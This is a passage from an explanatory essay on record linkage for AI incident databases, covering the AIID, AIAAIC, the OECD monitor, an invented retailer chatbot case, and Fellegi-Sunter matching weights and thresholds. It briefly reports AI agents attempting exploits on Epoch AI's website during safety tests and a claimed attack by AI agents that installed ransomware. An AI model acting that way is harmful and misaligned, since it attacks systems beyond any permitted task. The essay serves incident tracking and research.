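# Linking AI incident reports to the models and deployments that caused them

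## What has to be linked to what?

An AI incident database collects published accounts of harm involving AI systems, such as a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall or a doctored video in which a surgeon seems to endorse a quack remedy. Governments, companies and researchers use these databases to learn what goes wrong with AI and how often. Most of the accounts come from journalists, who rarely report which version of which model was running. Two newspapers can also describe the same event without naming any of the same companies. Someone therefore has to work out which accounts describe the same event and which system each one is about. Statisticians call this record linkage, which means deciding whether records refer to the same thing when they share no reliable identifier.

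Here, a report is one account of an event, such as a news article, a complaint, or a company's notification to a regulator. An incident is one event or continuous episode in which an AI system is alleged to have caused or nearly caused harm, and several reports may describe it. The developer is the organisation that built the model or system ("provider" in EU law). The deployer is the organisation that put the system to use where the harm occurred. One company can be both. These definitions are close to those in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), except that the guide's "deployer" also includes individuals, such as a scammer who uses a voice-cloning tool. Under the guide, editors should add a lawsuit or regulator's notice about an event already on file as another report of the existing incident, not open a new incident.

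Convention partly determines where one incident ends and another begins. Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database is a single entry covering a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped to label families as fraudsters. They write that an editor could record one event or one event per family, and has reasons for either.

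### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began at the Partnership on AI, a body of technology companies and non-profits, and now belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to maintain it. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled the database on aviation accident files and the public list of numbered software vulnerabilities. He gave each incident a number and attached the reports to it. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it belongs to an existing incident or needs a new number. Reports often arrive long after editors have opened the incident record, and McGregor wrote that matching them to it would need additional tools.

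For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the AIID in March 2025 and found 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. Each incident had between one and 58 reports, with an average of just under five. By January 2026 the database had over 5,000 reports, according to McGregor (2026) in *Funding the AIID*. The collection is growing quickly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, ending at 1618, and by mid-November the newest number on the home page was 1828. That number is only a rough count of incidents, because editors retire a number when two records turn out to describe the same incident.

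AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) describes itself as an independent, open, public interest initiative and publishes its repository as a spreadsheet. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, an undated notice on the research blog beSpacific. Here too, anyone can submit a case, and reviewers check it before it appears. The scope is wider than the AIID's, since a controversy can qualify without a clear harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC and 657 in the AIID on 5 May 2024. The beSpacific notice gives more than 1,000 entries for AIAAIC. Serial numbers don't give a reliable count here either, since some of the entries that Agarwal and Nene sampled were numbered above 1,400.

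The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is almost entirely automated. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those that seem to cover the same event. Language models then pick out the clusters that concern AI harm, write a title and summary for each, and group similar ones, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. On 22 November 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,273 results.

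That is more than ten times the AIID's highest number, but the OECD figure includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. One hazard on the November page was Google's plan to launch computing satellites on a Blue Origin rocket in 2029, with a note that no AI-related harm had occurred. The AIID would not list that plan as an incident.

The databases also record different facts about each case. Agarwal and Nene compared the AIID with AIAAIC and found six fields in common: the incident's number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Anyone checking whether an AIID entry and an AIAAIC entry concern the same event has little else to compare, and the incident numbers don't help because each database assigns its own.

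### One bad answer from a chatbot

In an invented case, Brackwell, a chain of home-improvement shops, has a chatbot on its website called Ask Brackwell. Brackwell pays another company, Corvane, for access to the language model behind it, Tern, which runs on Corvane's computers and answers requests that Brackwell's software sends over the internet. On 2 March a customer asks how to clear a shower drain. The chatbot recommends a bleach cleaner followed by an acid descaler, which together give off chlorine gas, and the customer spends the night in hospital. The local newspaper runs a story about Brackwell's chatbot and mentions no other company. A week later a technology site reports that Corvane's Tern put a man in hospital through "a retailer's shopping assistant".

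Three separate jobs follow from this.

An editor first has to recognize that the two articles describe the same event. The articles name different companies, so the editor has to rely on the date, the town, the two cleaning products and the night in hospital. This matching is called deduplication when the aim is to count each incident in a collection only once.

Then the editor has to connect the incident to organisations. In this case that comes almost free with the first job: the newspaper supplies the deployer, the technology site supplies the developer, and whoever joins the articles has both. An editor who misses the match ends up with two incidents, each lacking a company. (Plenty of real records lack one or the other.)

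Connecting the incident to a particular model version and deployment is harder, and linking the articles doesn't help if neither journalist knew these details. Brackwell's or Corvane's logs might identify them, but even insiders can fail to make the connection. Paeth and colleagues point out that customers may have modified the model, the logs may record too little, or someone may have destroyed them.

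An incident report can identify the event and the operator without identifying the model involved. In a case from autumn 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that AI agents had attempted exploits on its website during safety tests by another firm, Trajectory Labs. The AI Incident Database names both organisations in the title of Incident 1828. Trajectory had told Epoch that the agents were publicly available frontier models. Epoch named neither models nor developers because it had not verified which were involved and did not want to blame the wrong ones.

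"Which model" is itself a loose question. It can mean any of five things, and they are easiest to see on the Brackwell case:

1. The model family is Tern, a name that Corvane gives to a whole line of related models.
2. The model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that turn a question into an answer. Suppose it was Tern 3, as Corvane released it in January. If Corvane trains the model further, the result is a new version, whether or not the name changes.
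3. The configuration is everything around the weights that shapes behaviour. It includes the standing instructions that Brackwell sends along with every question (the system prompt), any filter for dangerous topics, the tool that looks things up in Brackwell's catalogue, and the software with which Corvane runs the model.
4. The product is Ask Brackwell, the thing the customer sees and the journalist names.
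5. The deployment is a model version in a given configuration, run by a given deployer for a given use: Tern 3, with the settings of early March, answering customers on Brackwell's website. The same chatbot on tablets for shop staff would be a different deployment.

The levels are ordered from those many companies share to those only Brackwell has, but they don't nest perfectly. A product can stay in use through a dozen model versions, and it can run on two at once if its owner is testing a replacement.

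Public accounts tend to name the model family or the product, because people know those names. Careful sources mix these levels too. Atherton and McGregor give ChatGPT as an example of a model in one place, but it is a product that OpenAI has run on many models. Elsewhere they warn that a system named in 2022 may not be technically the same as one with the same name in 2026. The AIID has an "implicated systems" field where editors enter both product and model names, and the guide describes no separate field for a version.

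The distinction between levels matters because the fault could be at any of them. If the dangerous advice came from the weights of Tern 3, every company that uses Tern 3 has the same problem and Corvane has to fix it. If Brackwell's catalogue listed the descaler as safe to use with bleach, only Brackwell has the problem, and warning Corvane's other customers would be a false alarm.

### Wrong links and missing links

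Linkage errors are either false matches, which join two records that refer to different things, or missed matches, which fail to join two records that refer to the same thing.

Extend the example a little. A database holds five reports:

- A is the local newspaper's story, which names Brackwell.
- B is the technology site's story, which names Corvane and Tern.
- C is a trade magazine's follow-up about Brackwell.
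- D and E are two articles about a pharmacy chain, Oldmere, whose chatbot also runs on Tern and gave similar advice to a different customer in another town.

Suppose reports A, B and C are actually about one incident, and D and E are about another. Pairs of reports are a convenient unit for counting matches, and here four pairs match: A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E.

Two measures describe how well a grouping does. Precision is the share of declared matches that are true. Recall is the share of true matches that the method finds. Here is how three imperfect groupings of the five reports come out:

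| Grouping | Pairs declared | Of these, true | Precision | Recall | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+C, B alone, D+E | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 3 |
| All five together | 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 1 |
| A+C, B+D+E | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 2 |

The top row shows the result when a cautious editor links reports only if they name the same company and the same customer. Every link is correct, but half of the true links are missing. The middle row shows the result of linking all reports that mention a shop chatbot and cleaning products. A method can usually raise recall only by accepting weaker evidence, which lowers precision.

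The bottom row is the most worrying. Report B is linked to the wrong incident because, like D and E, it names Tern. Half the links are wrong and half the true ones are missing, but the total of two incidents is still correct, so someone who checked only the total would miss the errors. Anyone trying to find out which retailer's chatbot had put the man in report B in hospital would get the wrong answer.

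The same terms apply when the link runs from an incident to a company or a version. An editor who enters a rival of Corvane as developer because most shop chatbots use the rival's model has made a false match. Leaving the field empty when the technology site has named Corvane is a missed match. False matches between versions can be very hard to see. Suppose Corvane moves its customers from Tern 3 to Tern 3.1 on 4 March. A researcher who puts the shower-drain question to Ask Brackwell on 10 March gets an answer from 3.1, and recording that version would be a false match if the incident happened before the switch.

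### Involvement and causation

None of this linking establishes that the system caused the harm. Suppose Brackwell's logs contain the question, the time and the chatbot's answer. They prove that the chatbot was involved, but leave open whether the customer would have mixed the cleaners anyway. He may have already poured the bleach, or ignored the warning on the bottle. To show causation, one has to say what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues count this among the facts about an incident that may be unattainable, not just unavailable to the person writing the record.

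The AIID's own test requires more than an AI system's presence but less than proof that it caused the harm. Atherton and McGregor have editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. If it would have, the event stays out of the database, however prominent the AI company is in the story. If not, the system counts as "implicated", which in their usage doesn't mean that it was the only or main cause, or that anyone has found a defect.

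A short summary can easily blur the difference between involvement and causation. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed the arrest of an intoxicated woman in Indiana whose Tesla, in self-driving mode, had run into construction equipment. The machine-written rationale beside the entry describes the self-driving mode as "directly leading to damage", though it also mentions that she was drunk. The news story supports the claim that the system was on, but investigators have to determine how much blame belongs to the software and how much to a driver too drunk to supervise it.

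Causation also has levels, and some causal questions are easier to answer than the one about the customer. If somebody kept the old version and configuration, engineers can repeatedly test whether Tern 3.1 would have given the same advice under Brackwell's settings, and whether Tern 3 would have given it without them. Any serious inquiry into causes therefore has to start by linking the incident to the exact deployment, although that link alone proves nothing about causes.

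Incident databases therefore record alleged harms. Their editors rely on public accounts and can't demand logs or question witnesses. The AIID does not adjudicate the claims it records. Its editors put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in a title until a court or regulator makes a finding, and a settlement without an admission doesn't change the wording. The OECD's definition of an incident requires that an AI system directly or indirectly *leads* to harm, not just that someone alleges it did, but the OECD states in a separate notice that it doesn't verify the news reports behind the entries. One entry from November 2026 describes more than 30 AI agents that broke into an unnamed company and installed ransomware within 14 minutes. According to the entry's rationale, nobody has independently verified the story, but the monitor still classes it as an incident.

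Attribution here means only saying that a particular organisation, model version or deployment was *involved* in an incident, and how certain this is.

### Who needs the links

How much linking is enough depends on who is using the incident report. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that the monitor should help governments identify high-risk systems and new risks as they appear. For that, a regulator needs at least the name of a company, so that it knows whom to question. In the Brackwell case, it would also want the version, to work out how many other shops might be giving the same advice.

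Developers need the most detail. An engineer at Corvane who hears that "Tern" gave dangerous advice can do little until she knows which weights, system prompt and tools it was using, and can reproduce the answer. McGregor listed engineers among the AIID's intended users, along with product managers and corporate risk officers. But critics cited by Richards and colleagues find that media reports generally lack the technical detail developers need to avoid repeating a mistake.

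A looser link is often enough for a deployer. McGregor imagined a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation. She searches the database for "translate" and finds the user who was arrested after his greeting, "good morning", was translated as "attack them". She can see that machine translations should carry a label without knowing which version of the software was involved. But if Brackwell were choosing between Tern and a rival model, it would want to know whether the incidents on file involved the versions now on sale, and whether the model or other retailers' settings caused them.

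A court hearing the injured customer's claim has to decide whom he can hold responsible, and it will usually have to address the question of causation that database editors leave open. Unlike an editor, it can compel the parties to produce records. An AIID entry might help a lawyer find similar cases, but Atherton and McGregor stress that its title is an editor's summary of what sources support, not a finding of liability.

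Researchers who count harms need to deduplicate reports first, or a story that 58 outlets covered may be counted as 58 separate injuries. Their other needs vary. Richards and colleagues studied who responds publicly after an AI failure, and for most of that they needed only the names of developers and deployers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident data, along with preventing repeats and checking whether safeguards work. Insurers need more than names, because an insurer pricing cover for Ask Brackwell would have to know how often deployments like it cause harm. That requires correct links and also a figure for exposure, the number of conversations in which something could have gone wrong, which linking news reports cannot provide.

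## How does record linkage decide whether two records match?

An editor comparing the two Brackwell articles has to weigh agreement on the date and the injury against the lack of any shared company name. Record linkage does this weighing numerically. The method began with birth and marriage records. In the 1950s Howard Newcombe, a geneticist at Atomic Energy of Canada, wanted to follow families through official records, partly to study the long-term effects of low doses of radiation on people. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959) set out to match 34,138 births in British Columbia with the parents' marriages, which they hoped to find among 114,471 marriage records. The birth and marriage records shared no identifying number, so the computer had to rely on surnames, initials, birthplaces, some ages and the place of the event. In about 10% of true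 pairs, at least one of the main items differed.

Their solution was to weigh each piece of evidence by how often it would occur by coincidence. If a birth record and a marriage record both say that the husband and wife were born in British Columbia, that is only weak evidence that the records concern the same couple, because the home province was a common birthplace and unrelated couples would often share it. But if both records say that he was born in Switzerland and she was born in New Zealand, they almost certainly concern the same couple.

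Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter (1969), two statisticians at Canada's statistics office, supplied the mathematics in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. Their theory covers "persons, objects or events", so it applies to AI incidents as well as to married couples.

### Match weights

The method needs two numbers for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when two records refer to the same thing. It is below 1 because records contain mistakes. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records refer to different things.

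Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1−m)/(1−u), which is normally less than 1. Newcombe's team took logarithms to base 2 so that the computer could add instead of multiply. The match weight is log₂(m/u) for agreement and log₂((1−m)/(1−u)) for disagreement. Each extra point doubles the odds, so 4 points multiply them by 16. A field that is blank in either record gets a weight of zero.

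Suppose an editor wants to know whether a new report belongs to a particular incident on file. The numbers in this table are invented, and so are the results calculated from them below:

| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | +1.7 | −3.8 |
| Product | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 | +4.1 | −2.7 |
| Date within a week | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
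| Country | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.25 | +1.2 | −2.6 |
| Harm described | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | +3.0 | −2.2 |

The developer field is better for ruling out matches than for confirming them. A few companies appear in a large share of incidents, so records of different incidents often share a developer by chance, but two accounts of one incident rarely name different developers.

Suppose the report and the incident agree on the first four fields. The four ratios multiply to about 5,450, and the weights add up to 12.4. This pattern of agreement is therefore about 5,450 times as common among true matches as among non-matches. The pair may still not be a match, because true matches are rare. If the database holds 2,000 incidents, and one incoming report in five belongs to one of them, only one report-incident pair in 10,000 is a true match.

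Among ten million such pairs, 1,000 are true matches, and about 654 of those agree on all four fields. The other 9,999,000 are non-matches, and about one in 8,000 of them also agrees on all four, or about 1,200 pairs. So the chance that the editor's pair is a true match is 654 out of 1,854, or about 35%.

If the two records also describe the same kind of harm, the ratio rises eightfold to about 43,600. The probability is now about 81%.

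### Counting one fact twice

That 81% is too high. The calculation treats each field as independent evidence, which is valid only under an assumption that Fellegi and Sunter spell out. Among true matches, an error in one field must not make an error in another more likely, and the same must hold for chance agreements among non-matches.

Product and developer violate this assumption. Two records that name the same product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, must also agree on the developer, so counting the developer as further evidence counts the same fact twice. Without the developer's factor of 3.2, the ratio drops from 43,600 to about 13,800 and the probability from 81% to about 58%.

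Simply deleting the developer field would waste information, since it still matters when the products differ. Fellegi and Sunter let related items share a group, provided that the groups themselves are independent. Here the editor can merge the two fields into one with three possible outcomes:

- If the product is the same, the odds go up by a factor of 17.
- If the developer is the same but the product is different, the factor is 0.4.
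- If the developers are different, it is 0.07.

In the last case, treating the fields as separate would have given a factor of about 0.01 for the two disagreements. Double counting exaggerates evidence against a match as well as evidence for it.

Other overlaps are less obvious. Most incidents with driver-assistance software are crashes, so two unrelated incidents involving the same product often involve the same harm. Suppose that happens half the time, instead of the one time in ten given in the table. Agreement on harm would then multiply the odds of a match by only 1.6, and the probability of a match would fall from 58% to about 22%.

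How much this matters depends partly on how much else the records contain. Fellegi and Sunter thought linkage "quite robust" to such violations if the files hold enough identifying information. The Canadian marriage records did, with two surnames, two birthplaces and two sets of initials. Incident databases hold much less, as the six fields shared by the AIID and AIAAIC show, so I expect linkage to be less robust for them. Fellegi and Sunter's claim also covers only which pairs end up linked, not the probabilities attached to them. An editor can therefore tolerate some double counting when using the weights only to rank candidates, but not when letting a computer link every pair with a probability above 80%.

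The standard model also judges each pair of records separately. As *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) points out, two matches that can't both be true often get probabilities that sum to more than one. For example, a report might agree equally well with two incidents on file and have a 58% chance of belonging to each. If the model allows the report to belong to at most one of them, the chances become about 37% for each and 27% for neither.

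### Common names and rare ones

The u for a field is an average over all its values, and it can be badly wrong for any one of them. For example, the u for developers would be 0.30 if OpenAI accounted for half the records, another company for a fifth, a third for a tenth, and many small ones for the rest. Agreement on OpenAI would then only roughly double the odds of a match, while agreement on a company that appears in one record in 500 would multiply them by nearly 500.

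Newcombe's team approximated the weight for agreeing on a particular value as −log₂ of that value's frequency. Fellegi and Sunter derived a fuller version that allows for errors and missing values. Winkler (2000), in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, contrasts two records that share the surname Smith with two that share Zabrinsky.

In the worked example, the 58% probability falls to 26% if the shared product is ChatGPT and ChatGPT appears in a fifth of all records. It rises to about 99% if the shared product is Ask Brackwell and one record in a thousand mentions it.

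In *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, Winkler (2000) found that frequency weights helped match two Los Angeles files of 20,000 people each. The number of pairs the computer accepted rose from 12,455 to 13,136, mostly because it could now accept people with rare names whose other details partly disagreed. The weights helped much less on files from St Louis, where 2,153 of the 2,777 records in the smaller file lacked a telephone number. Their main effect there was to raise the number of doubtful pairs from 157 to 269. Incident records are more like the St Louis files because they have empty developer and deployer fields.

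Missing fields make the two Brackwell articles hard to match. The local newspaper doesn't name Corvane or Tern, and the technology site doesn't name Brackwell or its chatbot, so the developer and product fields contribute nothing. Agreement on date, country and harm gives a match probability of only 7.5%. But the harm was unusual. If only one incident in a thousand involves mixing bleach with descaler, agreement on that detail multiplies the odds of a match by 800 instead of 8, and the probability rises to 89%. No incident database has a field for cleaning products, so comparing fields would miss the best evidence for this match, which is in the text of the articles.

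### Two thresholds and a pile for review

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions about a pair: link it, don't link it, or leave it as a "possible link" for a person to examine. The user first chooses the highest tolerable chance of linking a pair that doesn't match and of rejecting a pair that does.

The rule sorts every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement (five yes-or-no fields have at most 32) by likelihood ratio, from highest to lowest. It accepts patterns as links from the top down until the chance of a false match reaches its limit, and rejects patterns from the bottom up until the chance of a missed match reaches its limit. Pairs with the remaining patterns go to human review. The paper's central theorem is that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves a smaller share of pairs undecided.

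The rule is optimal only if the m's and u's are right. Each error rate is also conditional on whether a pair matches, so neither reflects how many pairs of each kind there are. Suppose the editor allows one false link in every 10,000 non-matching pairs. If there are 9,999 non-matching pairs for every matching one, that produces about one false link for every true match, so at best about half the links are right. Fellegi and Sunter note that the optimal rule would be different if the goal were to minimise the overall probability of error.

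Another option is to set the thresholds on the probability itself. *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, a pilot study from South Africa, partly did this by using an estimate of the share of true matches to choose a cutoff. In the incident example, linking automatically only above 95% requires a weight of 17.5, and rejecting automatically only below 5% requires a weight under 9.0. A pair that agrees on everything scores 13.7 once the developer is no longer counted twice. So with average weights the computer can't link any pair automatically, and an editor has to read every promising candidate. Agreement on a rare product name would add enough weight for the computer to link a pair.

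The lower threshold also makes the computer discard some true matches. One true match in ten has dates that disagree, and a pair that agrees on everything except the date scores about 5, which is below the threshold.

Many users choose their thresholds by eye. *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* describes the usual practice as sorting the pairs by weight and inspecting them to see where matches become more likely than not. Winkler aimed for less than 1% false matches in Los Angeles but called his cutoffs subjective, since he didn't know which pairs truly matched.

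Human review is also fallible. The South African study had two people judge each doubtful pair and a third decide when they disagreed. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of seminar slides from the Basque statistics office, compares matching done entirely by clerks with later operations in which a computer did most of the matching. Clerks working alone had a false match rate of 5%. By 1990 the computer matched 75% of the records, 200 clerks did the work of 3,000, and the false match rate was 0.2%.

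### Estimating m and u without labelled pairs

In practice, m and u have to be estimated. Estimating u, the rate of agreement among non-matches, is fairly easy because almost all randomly chosen pairs are non-matches, so their rate of agreement is close to u. A direct estimate of m, the rate of agreement among matches, requires a set of true matches, which is what you were trying to find.

Fellegi and Sunter found a way around this for three independent fields. There are seven unknowns (three m's, three u's and the number of matches), and counting how often different combinations of fields agree yields seven equations. Later practice replaced this with the expectation-maximisation or EM algorithm, a general method for estimating quantities when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is which pairs match. Winkler first presented his version in 1988. It goes as follows:

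1. Guess the m's, the u's and the overall share of pairs that match.
2. Use these guesses to calculate each pair's probability of being a match, as in the worked example.
3. Recalculate the m's and u's, counting every pair partly as a match and partly as a non-match, in proportion to that probability. The new share of matches is the average probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

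If three pairs have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the first two agree on product, the new m for product is (0.9 + 0.6) divided by (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1), or 0.94. The new u is (0.1 + 0.4) divided by (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9), or 0.36.

This can work even when nobody has labeled which pairs match, because true matches tend to agree on many fields at once, far more often than coincidence would explain, and the algorithm can fit that excess. Winkler and Thibaudeau, in *An Application of the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, used this method for the 1990 United States census and estimated all the crucial parameters from the files themselves.

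EM has two weaknesses that could matter for incident data. It can settle on different answers from different starting guesses, so Winkler recommends trying several and keeping the answer that fits the data best. It also only separates pairs into two groups with different patterns of agreement, and neither group is guaranteed to be the true matches. In a database of car crashes and chatbot scandals, the clearest division might be between pairs about the same kind of product and all other pairs. If only one pair in 10,000 is a match, the true matches could be too few to influence the result. I don't think anyone should trust EM weights for incident reports without checking them against some pairs that a person has judged.

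### Blocking

Comparing every possible pair of records quickly becomes impractical as the files grow. Two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion pairs, which Fellegi and Sunter considered too many for the largest computers of their day. To reduce the number of comparisons, a method called blocking compares two records only if they agree on a chosen item, such as a surname or postcode, and treats all other pairs as non-matches.

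The AIID hardly needs this for simple field comparisons, since 5,000 reports and 1,800 incidents make only nine million pairs. The OECD monitor's news supplier needs it more, because its 150,000 articles a day make about 11 billion pairs, not counting comparisons with the previous day's articles.

Newcombe and colleagues blocked on both spouses' surnames, which they first reduced to a code that ignores many spelling variations. Nearly 80% of the coded name pairs in the marriage file were unique, so most births had only one or two marriages to compare with. About half of the pairs compared were true matches, a far better starting point than one in 10,000. Blocking missed 1.6% of the true links because a misspelling had changed the code. Overall, they found about 98.3% of the true links, with 0.7% spurious ones. They warned that spurious links would increase in proportion to the size of the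 marriage file.

Blocking can lose many more matches than that. Winkler cut the 400 million possible pairs in his Los Angeles files to 249,000 by comparing only records that shared a census block and the first letter of the surname. He knew from experience that this would keep more than 70% of the matches, but not how many more.

A good blocking item divides the file finely but seldom disagrees in true pairs. In *Record Linking*, Newcombe (1967) scored each candidate item by the ratio of how finely it divides the file to how likely it is to disagree. He also suggested searching more than once with different items, so that a search by date of birth, for example, could still find a pair separated by a misspelled surname.

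In the invented incident database, the date is the obvious field to block on. If the computer compares a report only with incidents from within a week of it, it considers about 40 of the 2,000 but loses one true match in ten. Each remaining pair has a starting chance of about one in 220 instead of one in 10,000. That starting chance already accounts for the date, so the date's weight can't be added as well. The higher starting chance and the omitted weight cancel out, and the final probability is still 58%. Adding the date's weight anyway would count the date twice and give 98%.

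### Fixed rules, classifiers and language models

The simplest alternative to weights is a fixed rule, such as "link two records if product, date, country and harm all agree". The rule is easy to understand and needs no labelled pairs. But its result is always yes or no, with no measure of uncertainty. The Statistical Society of Canada notes that a single miscoded value can prevent a link even if the rest of the evidence is perfect.

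According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, fixed rules typically miss matches but produce few false ones. That finding comes from records of people, who have identifiers that incidents lack, such as dates of birth and health service numbers. With the numbers in the table, the rule just given would find 55% of the true matches, and only 58% of its links would be correct. A looser rule requiring the same developer, week and country would find 77% of the true matches, but only about 3% of its links would be correct.

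Another option is to train a classifier on pairs that people have labelled as matches or non-matches. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on pairs of products, songs, citations and companies, using training sets of 321 to 67,596 labelled pairs. The classifier takes both records as text, so it can use details that don't belong in any field, and it gives each pair a score between 0 and 1.

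A classifier's score can be read as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the pairs with a score of about 0.8 really match. Kamsteeg and colleagues found mild overconfidence. The average gap between the score and the actual match rate was at most about 5.5 percentage points, and a simple correction that pulls all scores towards the middle reduced it by up to 24%. However, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, and the gap was much larger in parts of the range with few pairs. A reviewer looking for doubtful cases would therefore find few in the middle, and their scores would be the least reliable.

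Matches can also be much rarer at full scale than in test data. Between 11% and 28% of the test pairs in that study were true matches. Suppose a classifier trained on pairs of which a quarter match gives a new pair a 95% probability of matching. If only one in 10,000 of the pairs it now classifies is a match, and the non-matches are otherwise similar, the correct probability is about 0.6%. Blocking reduces the difference in match rates, but somebody still has to correct for it.

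Language models can also judge whether two records match without any training for the task. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) describes a system called EnsembleLink. For each record, it runs one search by meaning and one by spelling, and each search picks up to 30 candidates. It then ranks these candidates with several scoring methods, giving less weight to any method whose first choice often differs from the consensus.

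Dasanaike compared EnsembleLink with two popular programs that use Fellegi and Sunter's model with EM. On voter records with names and birth years, all three linked nearly every voter correctly. The two older programs found almost none of the matches between bills and their summaries, or between Wikipedia articles and their English counterparts, because they compare strings of letters, and nearly all long texts differ about equally by that measure.

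This failure comes from comparing strings. Fellegi and Sunter's method of adding up weights still works if an editor or a language model first extracts the developer, date and harm from an article. Dasanaike's text tasks are easier than incident matching in one respect, because a Wikipedia article about a particular golfer has one obvious counterpart. Two news stories about chatbots that recommended dangerous cleaning mixtures may read almost identically but concern different people.

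EnsembleLink can rank candidate matches without labelled pairs, but Dasanaike used a small labelled set to choose the cutoff score for accepting a match. Using a fixed cutoff instead lowered performance by only 1.5 points on average, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. But on voter records where one in five people had no true match in the other file, the two older programs did better than EnsembleLink when none of the three had labels for choosing a cutoff. This matters here because many incoming reports describe an incident that isn't in the database yet. Reading EnsembleLink's scores as probabilities also requires a small labelled sample.

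So labelled pairs are hard to avoid, if only because they are needed to measure how often a method is wrong. If one pair in 10,000 matches, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will probably contain no matches. Newcombe's team concentrated on the doubtful pairs, those with a weight between −10 and +10. For each one, they went back to the original registration forms and compared the full first names, which the computer had not been given.

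## How are several reports recognised as one incident?

The articles about the Brackwell customer describe one man and one night in hospital, so an editor who sees the connection will file them as one incident. But if Ask Brackwell gave the same bad advice to a second customer in April, and she breathed in the gas too, the chatbot, the mistake and the injury would be the same as in March. Someone would have to decide whether to count this as one incident or two before an editor or a computer could sort the reports.

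### One incident, several, or variants of one

The question comes up often because an AI system can repeat a mistake wherever people use it. Popular chatbots have millions of users, and Paeth and colleagues note that even a rare error can affect thousands of them. The AIID has handled repeated harms in more than one way. It has separate entries for some Tesla crashes, including a pile-up in a tunnel, but Incident 711 covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to distinguish them.

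*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses a harder case, in which the AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Nobody had yet reported the system misidentifying a particular person, so the editors had not opened an incident. If someone later reported every misidentification, editors who created an entry for each one could not study many of them in depth, because every new entry takes their time.

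Their solution was the "variant", an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. Editors could file variants under that incident with little extra work. Each variant would still have its own number, so AIID:100.3 would mean variant 3 of the AIID's Incident 100.

In their current guide, Atherton and McGregor define a variant as a distinct incident that involves the same system and has "substantially similar" causes and harms. A similar topic alone isn't enough. The case of Brackwell's April customer fits this definition well, assuming nobody changed the chatbot in between.

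The Oldmere pharmacy case is less clear. Its chatbot also runs on Tern, so if "system" means the model, the case could be a variant of Brackwell's. But Atherton and McGregor's definition of a system includes interfaces, tools and data, which suggests the two chatbots are different systems. An editor would also need to know the cause. If Brackwell's catalogue wrongly listed the descaler as safe and Oldmere's did not, the causes differ even if the news stories look similar. So to recognise a variant, the editor may need facts about the model and its configuration that journalists seldom have.

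Some harms have no clear boundaries. Paeth and colleagues describe Russian disinformation campaigns that the AIID records as single incidents, although each contains many separate harmful acts. One of these acts, a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own entry because there was enough reporting about it. Atherton and McGregor now explicitly allow a campaign and an event within it to have separate entries if both are useful and the sources support them. A report about the event could then belong to two incidents, which causes difficulty for any program that assigns each report to exactly one.

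Under the guide's simpler procedure for ordinary submissions, editors search the existing incidents for the companies, systems, places, court cases and distinctive phrases in the new report, and try alternative spellings. If they can't tell whether the event is already recorded, they keep the report and ask for an editorial review.

A program trained on the AIID's groupings therefore learns these conventions too, and some of its "errors" will be decisions another editor might have made.

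### Finding the right incident for a new report

A computer can do much of the editor's search. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, built a program that ranks the incidents on file by their similarity to a new report. They used an AIID backup from October 2024 with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The program works like this:

1. It joins the report's title and text, does the same with each incident's title and description, and removes very common words.
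2. A small language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings.
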